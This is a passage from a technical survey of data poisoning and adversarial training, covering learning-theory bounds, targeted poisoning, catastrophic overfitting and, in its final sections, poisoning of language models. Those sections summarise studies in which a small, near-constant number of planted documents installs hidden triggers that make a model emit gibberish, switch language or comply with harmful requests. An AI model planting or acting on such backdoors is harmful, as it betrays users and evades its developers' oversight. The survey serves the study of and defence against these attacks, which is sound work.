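Solving for t gives an unavoidable error of ε/(1−ε), which is exactly the poisoning ratio, the number of bad examples per clean one. The error therefore grows in proportion to this ratio, without a threshold. Kearns and Li also proved a nearly matching positive result. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), any method that finds approximately consistent rules in a finite set tolerates malicious noise up to a constant times the error it aims for.

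A learner can do better if it is allowed to randomize its answers. In the example, tossing a coin on the disputed input gives an error of 5% under either rule. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that halving the error this way is possible in general with a reasonable amount of data, which settles a question open since 1999. The paper also finds the best possible error for adversaries who inspect the dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. The table shows the guarantees at 10% corruption, for two classes and ample data.

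| What the adversary does | Best error, fixed answers | Best error, random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a random 10% of the examples | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Picks 10% of the examples and replaces them | 20% | 15% |
| Picks 10% of the examples and changes their labels | 20% | 10% |

All six numbers grow linearly or almost linearly with ε. Blanc regards the bounds for fixed answers as somewhat artificial, because they depend on one input appearing many times in the data. Without such inputs, a learner can convert its random answers into fixed ones and keep about the same error.

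Much depends on whether the adversary can choose the examples. Diochnos shows that when examples are drawn at random and the adversary only decides whether to flip their labels, a learner that minimises training errors needs no more data than under random label noise. In this setting, it can reach a very low error at corruption rates that would prevent this under malicious noise.

### Poison aimed at one prediction

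Many attackers want a single mistake, such as one stolen photograph that a filter lets through, and do not care about overall accuracy. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a rule for how much of this kind of poison a dataset can bear. Let n be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to predict a given test input correctly. In a dataset of N examples, they conjecture, no defence can withstand more than about

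N/n

insertions and deletions, up to a constant factor. If 500 clean examples are enough and the dataset has 50,000, the limit is of the order of 100 changes, or 0.2%. The idea is that a random sample of n examples would then contain about one bad example, so the learner could no longer count on n clean ones.

Wang and colleagues prove results of this form for three artificial problems. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn the names of k classes. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and corrupting a share of about 1/k defeats any learner of a natural type. In the hardest, the learner must memorise unrelated labels for m inputs, and the same results hold with m in place of k. The third problem has k bell-shaped classes, and Δ measures how easily the two nearest can be told apart. They prove that the learner needs at least on the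 order of k/Δ clean examples and that corrupting a share of about Δ/k is enough to defeat it. Since k/Δ is only a lower bound, n, the number of clean examples actually needed, could be larger, so the two results do not quite establish the rule.

The conjecture seems too pessimistic when clean labels are uncertain. Suppose 55% of the clean labels for some input are "dog" and 45% are "cat". A majority vote needs about 160 examples to favour "dog" nine times out of ten, so the conjectured limit is around 0.6% of the data, up to a constant factor. But in a large dataset, an adversary has to flip about 5% of the labels to erase the lead. A constant factor cannot explain this gap, because halving the lead quadruples the number of examples needed, which cuts the conjectured limit to a quarter, but only halves the share of labels the adversary must flip.

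If the conjecture holds, DPA is close to the best possible defence. When it trains one model on each of N/n parts of n examples, most of the models predict correctly, and the attacker has to spoil a fixed share of them. Wang and colleagues strengthened DPA by making better use of the data. They trained on varied copies of each image, which roughly doubled the number of changes that DPA provably withstands on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a collection of German traffic signs, at similar accuracy. These gains don't depend on the conjecture.

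The rule applies to one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the rule may overestimate how much an attack can reduce overall accuracy, because the bad examples that spoil one prediction may not spoil another. The rule also allows the number of tolerable bad examples to grow with the dataset, whereas *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a roughly constant number was enough for an attack to succeed in ordinary language model training.

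Theorists have since proved how the error grows under such targeted attacks. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) consider an adversary who sees both the training set and the test example before corrupting a fraction ε of the training data. Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of the flexibility of the learner's set of rules. Hanneke and co-workers proved in 2022 that if one of the rules is perfect, the best achievable error is proportional to dε. If none is perfect, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable error exceeds that of the best rule by about √(dε), apart from logarithmic factors. Both are power laws that level off once ε reaches about 1/d. That value of ε agrees with the conjecture, since the number of clean examples needed also grows with d, but the error rises steadily as ε approaches it.

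The √(dε) rate again requires the learner to randomize its answers. A deterministic learner can fail abruptly, for example when an input's label is a fair coin toss. Given a million recorded tosses, the learner predicts the more common side and is wrong half the time, which is the best any learner can do. But one side typically leads by only about 1,000 tosses. An adversary who knows the next toss can reverse 1,000 of the recorded results, or 0.1%, and make the learner wrong about 98% of the time. With 100 times as many tosses, reversing 0.01% is enough. The share needed shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, so more data makes this learner easier to defeat. A learner whose probability of answering "heads" rises gradually with the number of recorded heads avoids the problem, because a few reversed results barely change that probability.

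### Measurements on individual images

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much targets differ in how easily they can be attacked. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images corrupted to make the network assign one test image to a chosen wrong class. For 100 pictures of planes, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight training runs and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of them.

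Images that the network had classified correctly throughout clean training were the hardest to attack. The table shows how the attack's success rate on pictures of dogs varied with the fraction of training data corrupted.

| Corrupted fraction | Consistently classified images | Inconsistently classified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.75% | 96% | 100% |
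| 1% | 96% | 99% |

Both columns rise gradually, but an individual image may still have a sharp threshold. Wang and colleagues expect the lethal dose to vary from image to image, and averaging over images with different thresholds produces a smooth curve.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether τ predicts which attacks are hard. These attacks had no fixed target parameters, so the researchers instead calculated τ for a slightly altered clean network that makes the desired mistake. For each true class, they compared the hardest wrong class to induce with the easiest. The harder one had the higher average τ for eight of the ten true classes, all except dogs and horses. The values varied so much between images that their standard deviation was usually larger than their average.

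τ was worse at predicting the dose needed. The average values of τ were all below 0.4%, so a budget of 1% should have been ample, but the hardest attacks on planes still failed 43% of the time. This is expected, because τ gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for success. It can roughly rank the attacks, but it can't predict the dose at which they start to work.

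## Adversarial training and the strength of the attack

An attacker can make a model fail by altering its training data (poisoning) or by altering its inputs after training. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier label a picture of a dog as "cat". Adversarial training, the most reliable known defence, applies such changes to the training images and trains the network to label them correctly.

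Adversarial training experiments usually vary the perturbation radius r, the largest change allowed to an input, rather than the share of corrupted examples. The attack alters every training image and keeps every label, so the corrupted fraction is 100% at any radius above zero. A sudden failure as r grows is therefore a threshold in attack strength, not in the amount of bad data. But some failures do depend on what the training data contain. A faint pattern in the images can cause a collapse, and wrong labels can lower the largest radius at which training still works.

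### One-step and multi-step attacks

Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min<sub>θ</sub> (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>|δ| ≤ r</sub> loss(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> + δ), y<sub>i</sub>),

where f<sub>θ</sub> is the network, x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are a training image and its label, and δ is the change to the image. The limit usually applies to each pixel separately. With r = 8/255, each pixel can become lighter or darker by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

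Finding the worst δ exactly is intractable for a deep network, so trainers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, and then moves every pixel by the full r in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = r × sign(∇<sub>x</sub> loss).

This is the exact worst case if the loss is linear within the allowed range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies less on that assumption. It takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and moves any pixel that exceeds the limit back to it. Training with PGD takes up to ten times as long as ordinary training.

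FGSM's one-step shortcut can fail badly if the loss is curved. Suppose that, along the direction of the attack, the loss rises from 0.2 at the original image to 3 at a quarter of the radius, then falls to 0.1 at the full radius. FGSM steps directly to the full radius, where the loss is only 0.1, while PGD takes smaller steps and reaches the peak. A network with such a loss does well in one-step training but has no real protection.

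### Collapse within an epoch

This can happen suddenly in the middle of training, an event called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at r = 8/255. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the network every 25 batches, and found that most of the fall happened within 75 batches.

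The table shows two such collapses. The first two rows come from a run in which Pan saved the network every 100 batches. The last two come from *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where each FGSM step started from a randomly altered image.

| Experiment | Stage of training | Clean images | FGSM attack | Ten-step PGD attack |
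|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | Just before the collapse | 73% | not given | 44% |
| Pan | 100 batches later | 80% | not given | 11% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Best network under PGD | 54.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | End of training | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% |

Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a strong attack, disappears while clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM improve. A feedback loop causes this. As the network learns, its loss becomes more curved around the training images, until the single FGSM step starts to miss the peak of the loss and the altered images become easy to classify. The network then no longer has to learn robustness, and further training works much like training on clean images, which is why clean accuracy rises. Because FGSM now finds no errors, the trainer can't detect the failure from the training loss either.

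Even a weak multi-step attack can miss the problem. In Pan's experiment, measured accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse.

The change is abrupt in training time, but it does not affect all images at once. Pan followed 1,000 validation images through the collapse and found that 16% of those the network had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The first to fail were mostly images for which the correct class had only a small lead over the others. The images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network.

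### How the onset depends on the radius

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested radii from 1/255 to 16/255 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) report that plain FGSM collapsed at radii above 6/255, and FGSM with a random start above 9/255. They extended the safe range to 11/255 by letting the random start and the step together exceed the radius, which also raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.6% to 47.6%.

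These apparent thresholds in r depend on how long training lasts. At 8/255, plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 13 in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's training and between epochs 19 and 21 in Pan's. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021), it collapsed around epoch 30. The version with a random start also collapsed at 8/255 in their runs, but only around epoch 180, so stopping after 100 epochs would have made 8/255 look safe for that version.

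The limits also depend on the dataset. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start lost its robustness after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. This reverses the order on CIFAR-10, where plain FGSM fails first.

Comparison with multi-step training shows that the sharp failure comes from the one-step shortcut. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with multi-step PGD and one-step FGSM. A larger radius makes the task harder for either method, and robust accuracy with PGD fell from 50.6% at r = 8/255 to 29.2% at 16/255, but with FGSM it was zero at both radii.

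### A pattern in the training images can cause the collapse

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also showed that an alteration of the training data can cause the collapse at a radius that is normally safe. They gave each class of CIFAR-10 its own pattern of light and dark areas, v(y), and added it faintly to every image of that class:

new image = x + βv(y).

The strength β is how much the pattern changes each pixel. Every label stays correct, and the pattern perfectly predicts the label. The researchers then trained an 18-layer network with FGSM at different values of r and β, three times for each combination.

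At r = 2/255, the network did not collapse at any pattern strength β. At 8/255, it collapsed at most strengths, as it does on the original images. At 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images is stable, but robust accuracy fell to zero when β was close to r. When β was much smaller than r, robust accuracy stayed about the same. When β was much larger, robust accuracy rose because the pattern alone was enough to classify the images even under attack.

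A simple calculation shows why the middle range is dangerous. A classifier that uses only the pattern measures how strongly it is present in the image. The pattern adds β to this measurement, but the original image can add or subtract up to γ if it happens to resemble the pattern or its opposite. The classifier is always right on clean images if β is larger than γ, but an attacker can change its answer once r exceeds β − γ. A pattern with β near r is therefore an excellent clue on clean images but not enough under attack, so a robust network has to combine it with the shapes and textures of the real objects.

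Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which features the networks used at r = 6/255 and β = 8/255 by showing each network images with the right pattern, with no pattern, and with the pattern of another class. The PGD network used both the pattern and the original content. The FGSM network did the same until it collapsed around epoch 8, and after that it used only the pattern. A network trained without any attack also used only the pattern.

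Combining the two clues made the loss more curved. The curvature rose steeply at first in both kinds of adversarial training. It then levelled off with PGD, but with FGSM it rose sharply again at the collapse, ending at 100 times the PGD network's value. As a control, the researchers removed everything that overlapped with the patterns from each original image, which made γ zero. The pattern alone is then robust whenever β is larger than r, so the network never needs to combine clues. In this version, none of the tested combinations of r and β caused a collapse, and the curvature stayed low.

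They reproduced the effect on four other image collections and on a larger network. On one of the collections, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the collapse also kept PGD from revealing the weakness, and only AutoAttack, a stronger set of several attacks, revealed it.

Changing the data can also prevent a collapse. Removing the finest detail from CIFAR-10 images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD reached on the same images. At 16/255, robust accuracy stayed at zero even with this detail removed.

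These experiments are the closest link between catastrophic overfitting and corrupted data. Someone who can edit a training set could make one-step training fail at a radius that the trainer had found safe on clean images, without changing any label. Unusually, a stronger pattern can be harmless where a weaker one does damage. But the researchers altered every image, so the results give no threshold for the fraction of images corrupted. If only a few images had the pattern, it would help the network classify only those few, so relying on it would reduce the training loss less.

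The same mechanism may also explain collapses on unaltered images, but this is less certain. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues consider it the most likely cause in general. The curvature rises in the same two stages on the original CIFAR-10, and they prove that for some problems a linear rule is accurate but only a non-linear one is robust. Still, nobody can list the natural clues in photographs and their strengths, as these researchers could for their own patterns.

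### Explanations and remedies since 2025

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few abnormal examples appear before the collapse, and that the one-step attack lowers the loss on them instead of raising it. Penalizing these examples prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed length of the training attack's step. They took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different lengths. It still did well against steps of 6/255 but failed against steps of 2/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly at about the distance where the training attack always landed, but not closer in. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had earlier also found that small steps did more harm than large ones.

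Teymourian and colleagues' remedy draws a random step length for every pixel and lowers the maximum length when the gradients at the start and end of the step disagree, a sign that the loss is curving. Training already calculates both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, the agreement between the gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. They report that the method prevented collapse across their datasets and networks with a single set of settings.

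Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a poisoned model respond to a small trigger in the input. In their view, the one-step perturbations of a collapsed network contain a weak pattern for each class, which the network uses to predict the label. If they are right, the training procedure corrupts its own data much as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did by hand. Any such pattern must be faint, because the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse. Retraining a collapsed network on clean images helped only for a while, but penalising weights far from their layer's average kept training stable.

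To explain the collapse, Pan compared the collapsed network with a running average of its recent weights, which was still robust, and then moved in small steps from the average to the collapsed weights. Along the whole path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Since the loss is almost flat in this direction, its gradient does not push the weights back toward the average.

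Pan therefore resets the network to its running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. In one run, resetting at 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a 10-point limit, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

With resets, none of Pan's four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, compared with two of four without them. Mean accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.5%, about the same as for the best multi-step method in the comparison, with about half the training time. This is thin evidence, since only one of the four runs with resets needed a reset, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The method also needs an additional training penalty to keep the average robust. In plain FGSM training, the average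 eventually deteriorates too, and resetting to it doesn't help.

### When more data makes the model worse

Adversarial training can also fail without any shortcut when the radius is too large relative to the differences between the classes. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study how this affects accuracy on clean inputs as the training set grows. Their main model is simple enough to solve by hand.

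Take one input x and two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The input is normally distributed around yμ, with standard deviation σ, so μ is the strength of the class signal. The model has a single weight w between −W and W, and its loss on an example is −ywx. An attacker who can shift x by up to r raises this loss by r|w|. Training on n examples therefore maximises

wu − r|w|,

where u is the average of yx over the training set. As n grows, u settles at μ.

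Min and colleagues state three results for the clean loss. If r is well below μ, more data always helps. If r is only slightly below μ, more data helps at first, then hurts, then helps again, and the harmful stretch grows without limit as r approaches μ. If r is at least μ, more data hurts from some point on.

Their proof uses a formula from an earlier paper for the trained weight, w = W × sign(u − r × sign(u)). This formula is wrong when u lies between −r and r. For example, if u = 0.5 and r = 1, it gives w = −W, and the objective wu − r|w| is then −1.5W, which is worse than the 0 given by a weight of zero. The correct solution is W × sign(u) if |u| is larger than r, and zero otherwise.

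The correction changes the result. The table shows the average clean loss, divided by W, for μ = 1 and σ = 2. The best possible value is −1, and a model that ignores its input scores 0.

| Training examples | r = 0.5, published formula | r = 0.9, published formula | r = 1.1, published formula | r = 0.9, corrected | r = 1.1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.35 | −0.33 |
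| 4 | −0.57 | −0.34 | −0.20 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
| 16 | −0.73 | −0.20 | 0.11 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 64 | −0.95 | −0.31 | 0.31 | −0.66 | −0.34 |
| 400 | −1.00 | −0.68 | 0.68 | −0.84 | −0.16 |
| 1,600 | −1.00 | −0.95 | 0.95 | −0.98 | −0.02 |

With the published formula, the loss at r = 0.9 rises between 4 and 16 examples and then falls, which is the middle regime. With the corrected weight, more data helps at every radius below μ, so the middle regime disappears from this model. Above μ, more data still eventually hurts, but the classifier learns to ignore its input instead of learning to swap the classes.

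A sharp boundary remains at r = μ. With unlimited data, the weight is W just below this radius and zero just above it. With n examples, the change is spread over a range of radii proportional to σ/√n, so the transition sharpens as the dataset grows. This is a threshold in the strict sense, but in the radius rather than the corrupted fraction.

The middle regime may still exist in other problems. Min and colleagues also simulated a classifier that counts errors instead of using the linear loss. With a signal strength of 1, its error rose and then fell as data were added at attack radii between 0.7 and 1. For a support vector machine, more data began to hurt rather than help at a radius between 0.5 and 0.7, well below the signal strength of 1 in each input. In linear regression, this change came at a radius between 0.6 and 0.8 for normally distributed inputs, but between 4 and 7 for whole-number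 inputs. Different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, which may make it harder for an attacker to confuse them.

Another of their examples shows how extra data can do harm. There are N positions along a line, each with one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ. The classifier's boundary can have a different height at each position, and stays as close to zero as the training data allow. Suppose the training set contains the positive point at some position. To protect it against a shift of r, the boundary there has to move down to μ − r. If r is larger than 2μ, the boundary is then below the negative point, so the classifier gets that point wrong. Each new position in the training set adds another mistake, and the expected error after n examples is ½(1 − (1 − 1/N)<sup>n</sup>), which rises towards 50%. If r is less than 2μ, the error is zero however many examples there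 are.

The linear model has a sharp boundary only because it has a single signal strength. With many inputs of different strengths, the same solution applies to each input separately, so training drops an input once r exceeds that input's μ. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average clean score with unlimited data is (1 − r²) times its maximum, so it declines gradually as r increases.

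### Robust overfitting as a form of label noise

Multi-step training has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider this distinct from the sudden collapse. They used a penalty that kept one-step training from collapsing for up to 200 epochs, but robustness on the test set still got slightly worse with more than 30 epochs of training.

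Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute the decline to the labels. Adversarial training gives each altered image the label of the original, but the alteration can make the image more ambiguous. If the original was certainly a dog and the altered version is a dog with probability 90%, the label "dog" is too confident. Dong and colleagues count this as label noise of at least 10%, because labels drawn from the true probabilities would differ from the assigned ones that often.

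They prove a lower limit for this noise. Apart from an allowance for the size of the sample, it is

(r/2)(1 − q)(s/L) − (r²/4)M.

Here q is the average probability of the assigned label for a clean image, L is an upper bound on how steeply that probability changes as the image changes, and s and M are the smallest and largest curvatures of the probability near the image. The limit has no threshold in r. At small radii it grows in proportion to r and to 1 − q, so it is higher for ambiguous datasets.

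Several experiments support the explanation. Dong and colleagues applied adversarial changes to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then used standard training on the fixed, altered images. The network clearly overfitted at r = 16/255, but not on the original images. Random noise with a radius of 80/255, which changes the pixels far more but does not push the images towards another class, caused no overfitting. In adversarial training, the overfitting disappeared at small radii and also when they used only images that other networks had classified with high confidence.

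*Soften to Defend* (2024) likewise finds that test accuracy keeps improving at small radii, while the model overfits at large ones. Both papers propose softer labels, which give some probability to other classes. Dong and colleagues take these probabilities from a network already trained adversarially.

This label noise differs from a careless annotator's mistakes because every altered copy of a dog picture keeps the label "dog", however ambiguous the copy is, so no wrong class can outnumber the right one. The harm arises because the network learns to be too certain and the attack makes images of different classes more alike. The voting threshold of (K−1)/K for K classes therefore doesn't predict when robust overfitting begins. The decline can also reverse. When Dong and colleagues trained a fairly large network for more than 1,000 epochs, its robust error eventually fell again, while a medium-sized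 network kept getting worse and a small one never overfitted.

### Wrong labels and robust accuracy

Ordinary wrong labels can do more harm to robust accuracy than to clean accuracy. A network can memorise wrong labels and keep high clean accuracy if each one affects only a small region around its image. But an attacker can move a new picture into any such region within the radius r. If K separately memorised labels affect that neighbourhood, and each is wrong with probability ε, the attacker finds at least one wrong answer with probability

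1 − (1−ε)<sup>K</sup>.

With K = 10, this is 40% at 5% wrong labels and 89% at 20%. The first wrong labels do the most damage, so the curve has no flat start. One wrong label nearby can be enough for an attack to succeed, even if correct labels would outvote it.

Adversarial training limits this kind of memorisation, because the network would have to fit each wrong label over the whole range of allowed changes and not just at one point. The linear model of Min and colleagues shows a different cost. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels reduces the average u from μ to (1−2ε)μ. Training then fails once r exceeds (1−2ε)μ, so the critical corrupted fraction is

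ε* = ½(1 − r/μ).

Without adversarial training, r is zero and the limit is the usual 50% for two classes. The limit falls to 25% if r is half the signal strength, and to 10% if r is 80% of it. Past each limit, a robust classifier still exists, but the attack is stronger than the remaining signal. Logistic regression with one input has the same limit, because its best weight also stays at zero until the average of yx exceeds r.

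With many inputs of different strengths, the threshold becomes less sharp. The table shows the average clean score as a share of its maximum, assuming unlimited data and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. This share is 1 − (r/(1−2ε))², or zero when r is larger than 1−2ε.

| Wrong labels | No adversarial training | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| 10% | 100% | 94% | 61% |
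| 20% | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| 30% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The threshold stays at 50% without adversarial training, but with it the score starts to decline as soon as any labels are wrong and reaches zero earlier, without a jump. These figures are for a linear model with an unusual loss, so they can't be used to predict the numbers for a deep network.

*rSDNet* (2026) proposes a full training method with a loss meant to resist both wrong labels and adversarial changes. For symmetric noise below the voting threshold of (K−1)/K, the paper proves an upper limit on how much the noise can raise the method's expected loss. The proof doesn't bound accuracy under attack, so robust accuracy could decline well before that threshold.

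## Language models trained on partly corrupted text

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Pre-training uses billions of tokens, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues on a much smaller set, often a few thousand questions with example answers. Corrupted text can enter at either stage, and how much it takes to cause harm depends on what counts as harm. For example, a model can predict ordinary text almost as well as one trained on clean text and still react to a phrase that someone planted in its training data.

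### General quality declines along a power law

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how bad text affects a model's ability to predict clean text. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The damage is the relative increase

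Δ = P<sub>poisoned</sub>/P<sub>clean</sub> − 1,

where P<sub>clean</sub> is the perplexity of a model with the same design and training schedule but no bad text. The models had between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters. The bad text was either random characters or French translations of English documents. The researchers inserted it among the clean documents and counted the corrupted fraction ε in tokens.

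For both kinds of bad text, the damage roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cε<sup>a</sup>,

which has no special corruption level. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with the model and the length of training. In the smaller models it started near 1 and fell as training continued, while in the larger ones it rose above 1. At the end of the planned training, both C and a were higher for larger models. This comparison of sizes is not quite clean, because the largest model trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the researchers' formula for training budgets gives for its size.

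Their bad text may also be less harmful than most, because every bad passage followed the same marker, and a model could learn to predict nonsense only after that marker. Unmarked bad text would be harder to separate from the rest and would probably do more damage at the same ε.

An exponent below 2 is surprising for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its loss on clean text is θ²/2, and its loss on bad text is (θ−1)²/2. Training on the mixture minimises

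(1−ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ−1)²/2,

which gives θ = ε and raises the clean loss by ε²/2. The parameter moves in proportion to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage grows with the square. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is generally 2 whenever the losses are smooth and clean training has reached a proper minimum.

They propose that exponents below 2 come from rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. Suppose a training method limits the influence of any example to some level τ. Raising τ preserves more of the information in the extreme examples, so the error from losing it shrinks like τ<sup>−β</sup>. But it also lets bad examples pull harder, which adds an error of ετ<sup>γ</sup>. At the best τ the two errors are of the same order, and the damage is proportional to

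ε<sup>2β/(β+γ)</sup>.

With β and γ both equal to 1, the damage grows in proportion to ε.

To make this exact, they solved a regression problem in which an input exceeds size t with probability t<sup>−q</sup>, so a smaller q makes extreme inputs more likely. The exponent depended on the amount of data per parameter.

| Tail parameter q | Exponent, fixed number of examples per parameter | Exponent, ample data |
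|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

When data are scarce, each parameter depends on only a few examples, so a corrupted example spoils it, and the corrupted fraction determines how many parameters are spoiled. When data are ample, every parameter receives both clean and corrupted examples, and the clean ones dilute the corrupted ones. In simulations with q = 2, the exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as the data per parameter became scarcer. Letting parameters and data grow together created a threshold in Huber regression, but here it only changes the exponent.

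The link from this regression to language models is much more speculative, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that stopping training after a finite time acts like the limit τ, because the model has not yet learned the directions in which its loss is nearly flat. But they derive the fractional exponent for training times that increase as ε shrinks, whereas their experiments compare different values of ε at the same training time. At a fixed time, their formula for the damage is the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε², which can look like a power law over a limited range. For example, between 1% and 10% corruption, ε + 10ε² grows by about the same factor as ε^1.26. An exponent between 1 and 2 is therefore weak evidence for their mechanism, and the formula does not explain the exponents that fell below 1. Neither problem affects the measured curves, which rise smoothly.

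### A hidden trigger takes a number of documents, not a share

Perplexity on clean text is a poor way to detect a backdoor, because clean text does not contain the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* studied a trigger that makes a model write gibberish. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

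The attack failed with 100 corrupted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Two further experiments more directly separated the effect of the number of bad examples from that of their share of the data. In one, the team continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success rate depended mainly on how many bad examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from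 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

Clean text probably fails to dilute the attack because ordinary documents do not contain the trigger. Nearly all the training text that does contain it is therefore corrupted, however large the dataset. Similarly, correct labels for other dogs could not offset the poodles labelled "cat".

This kind of harm should therefore be measured by the number of corrupted documents rather than their fraction of the dataset. The critical fraction shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, as the breakdown point of the mean does. At the same number of corrupted documents, the results for different model sizes are nearly identical, so the change does not become more abrupt in larger models. How abrupt it is remains unknown, because the team tested no count between 100 and 250.

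Factors other than the number of bad examples also matter. The model needed more bad examples when many were packed into each training step, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the safety training that commercial models go through before release.

### Fine-tuning on a mixture of right and wrong answers

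Most errors in a fine-tuning set have no trigger. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers about coding, finance, health or law. They made 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers wrong. The errors were obvious or subtle, except in coding, where all were obvious. A language model graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in the same field. The table shows the percentage it rated poor or dangerous.

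| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Health, obvious | Health, subtle | Legal, obvious | Legal, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 75% | 29 | 58 | 6 | 56 | 22 | 41 | 10 |
| 90% | 49 | 85 | 67 | 77 | 84 | 90 | 85 |

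In Ouyang and colleagues' results, nearly all of the harm appears when more than 50% of the data is wrong. They warn in their abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically degrades performance, but the table does not support this, and they call the effect of such amounts insignificant in their results section.

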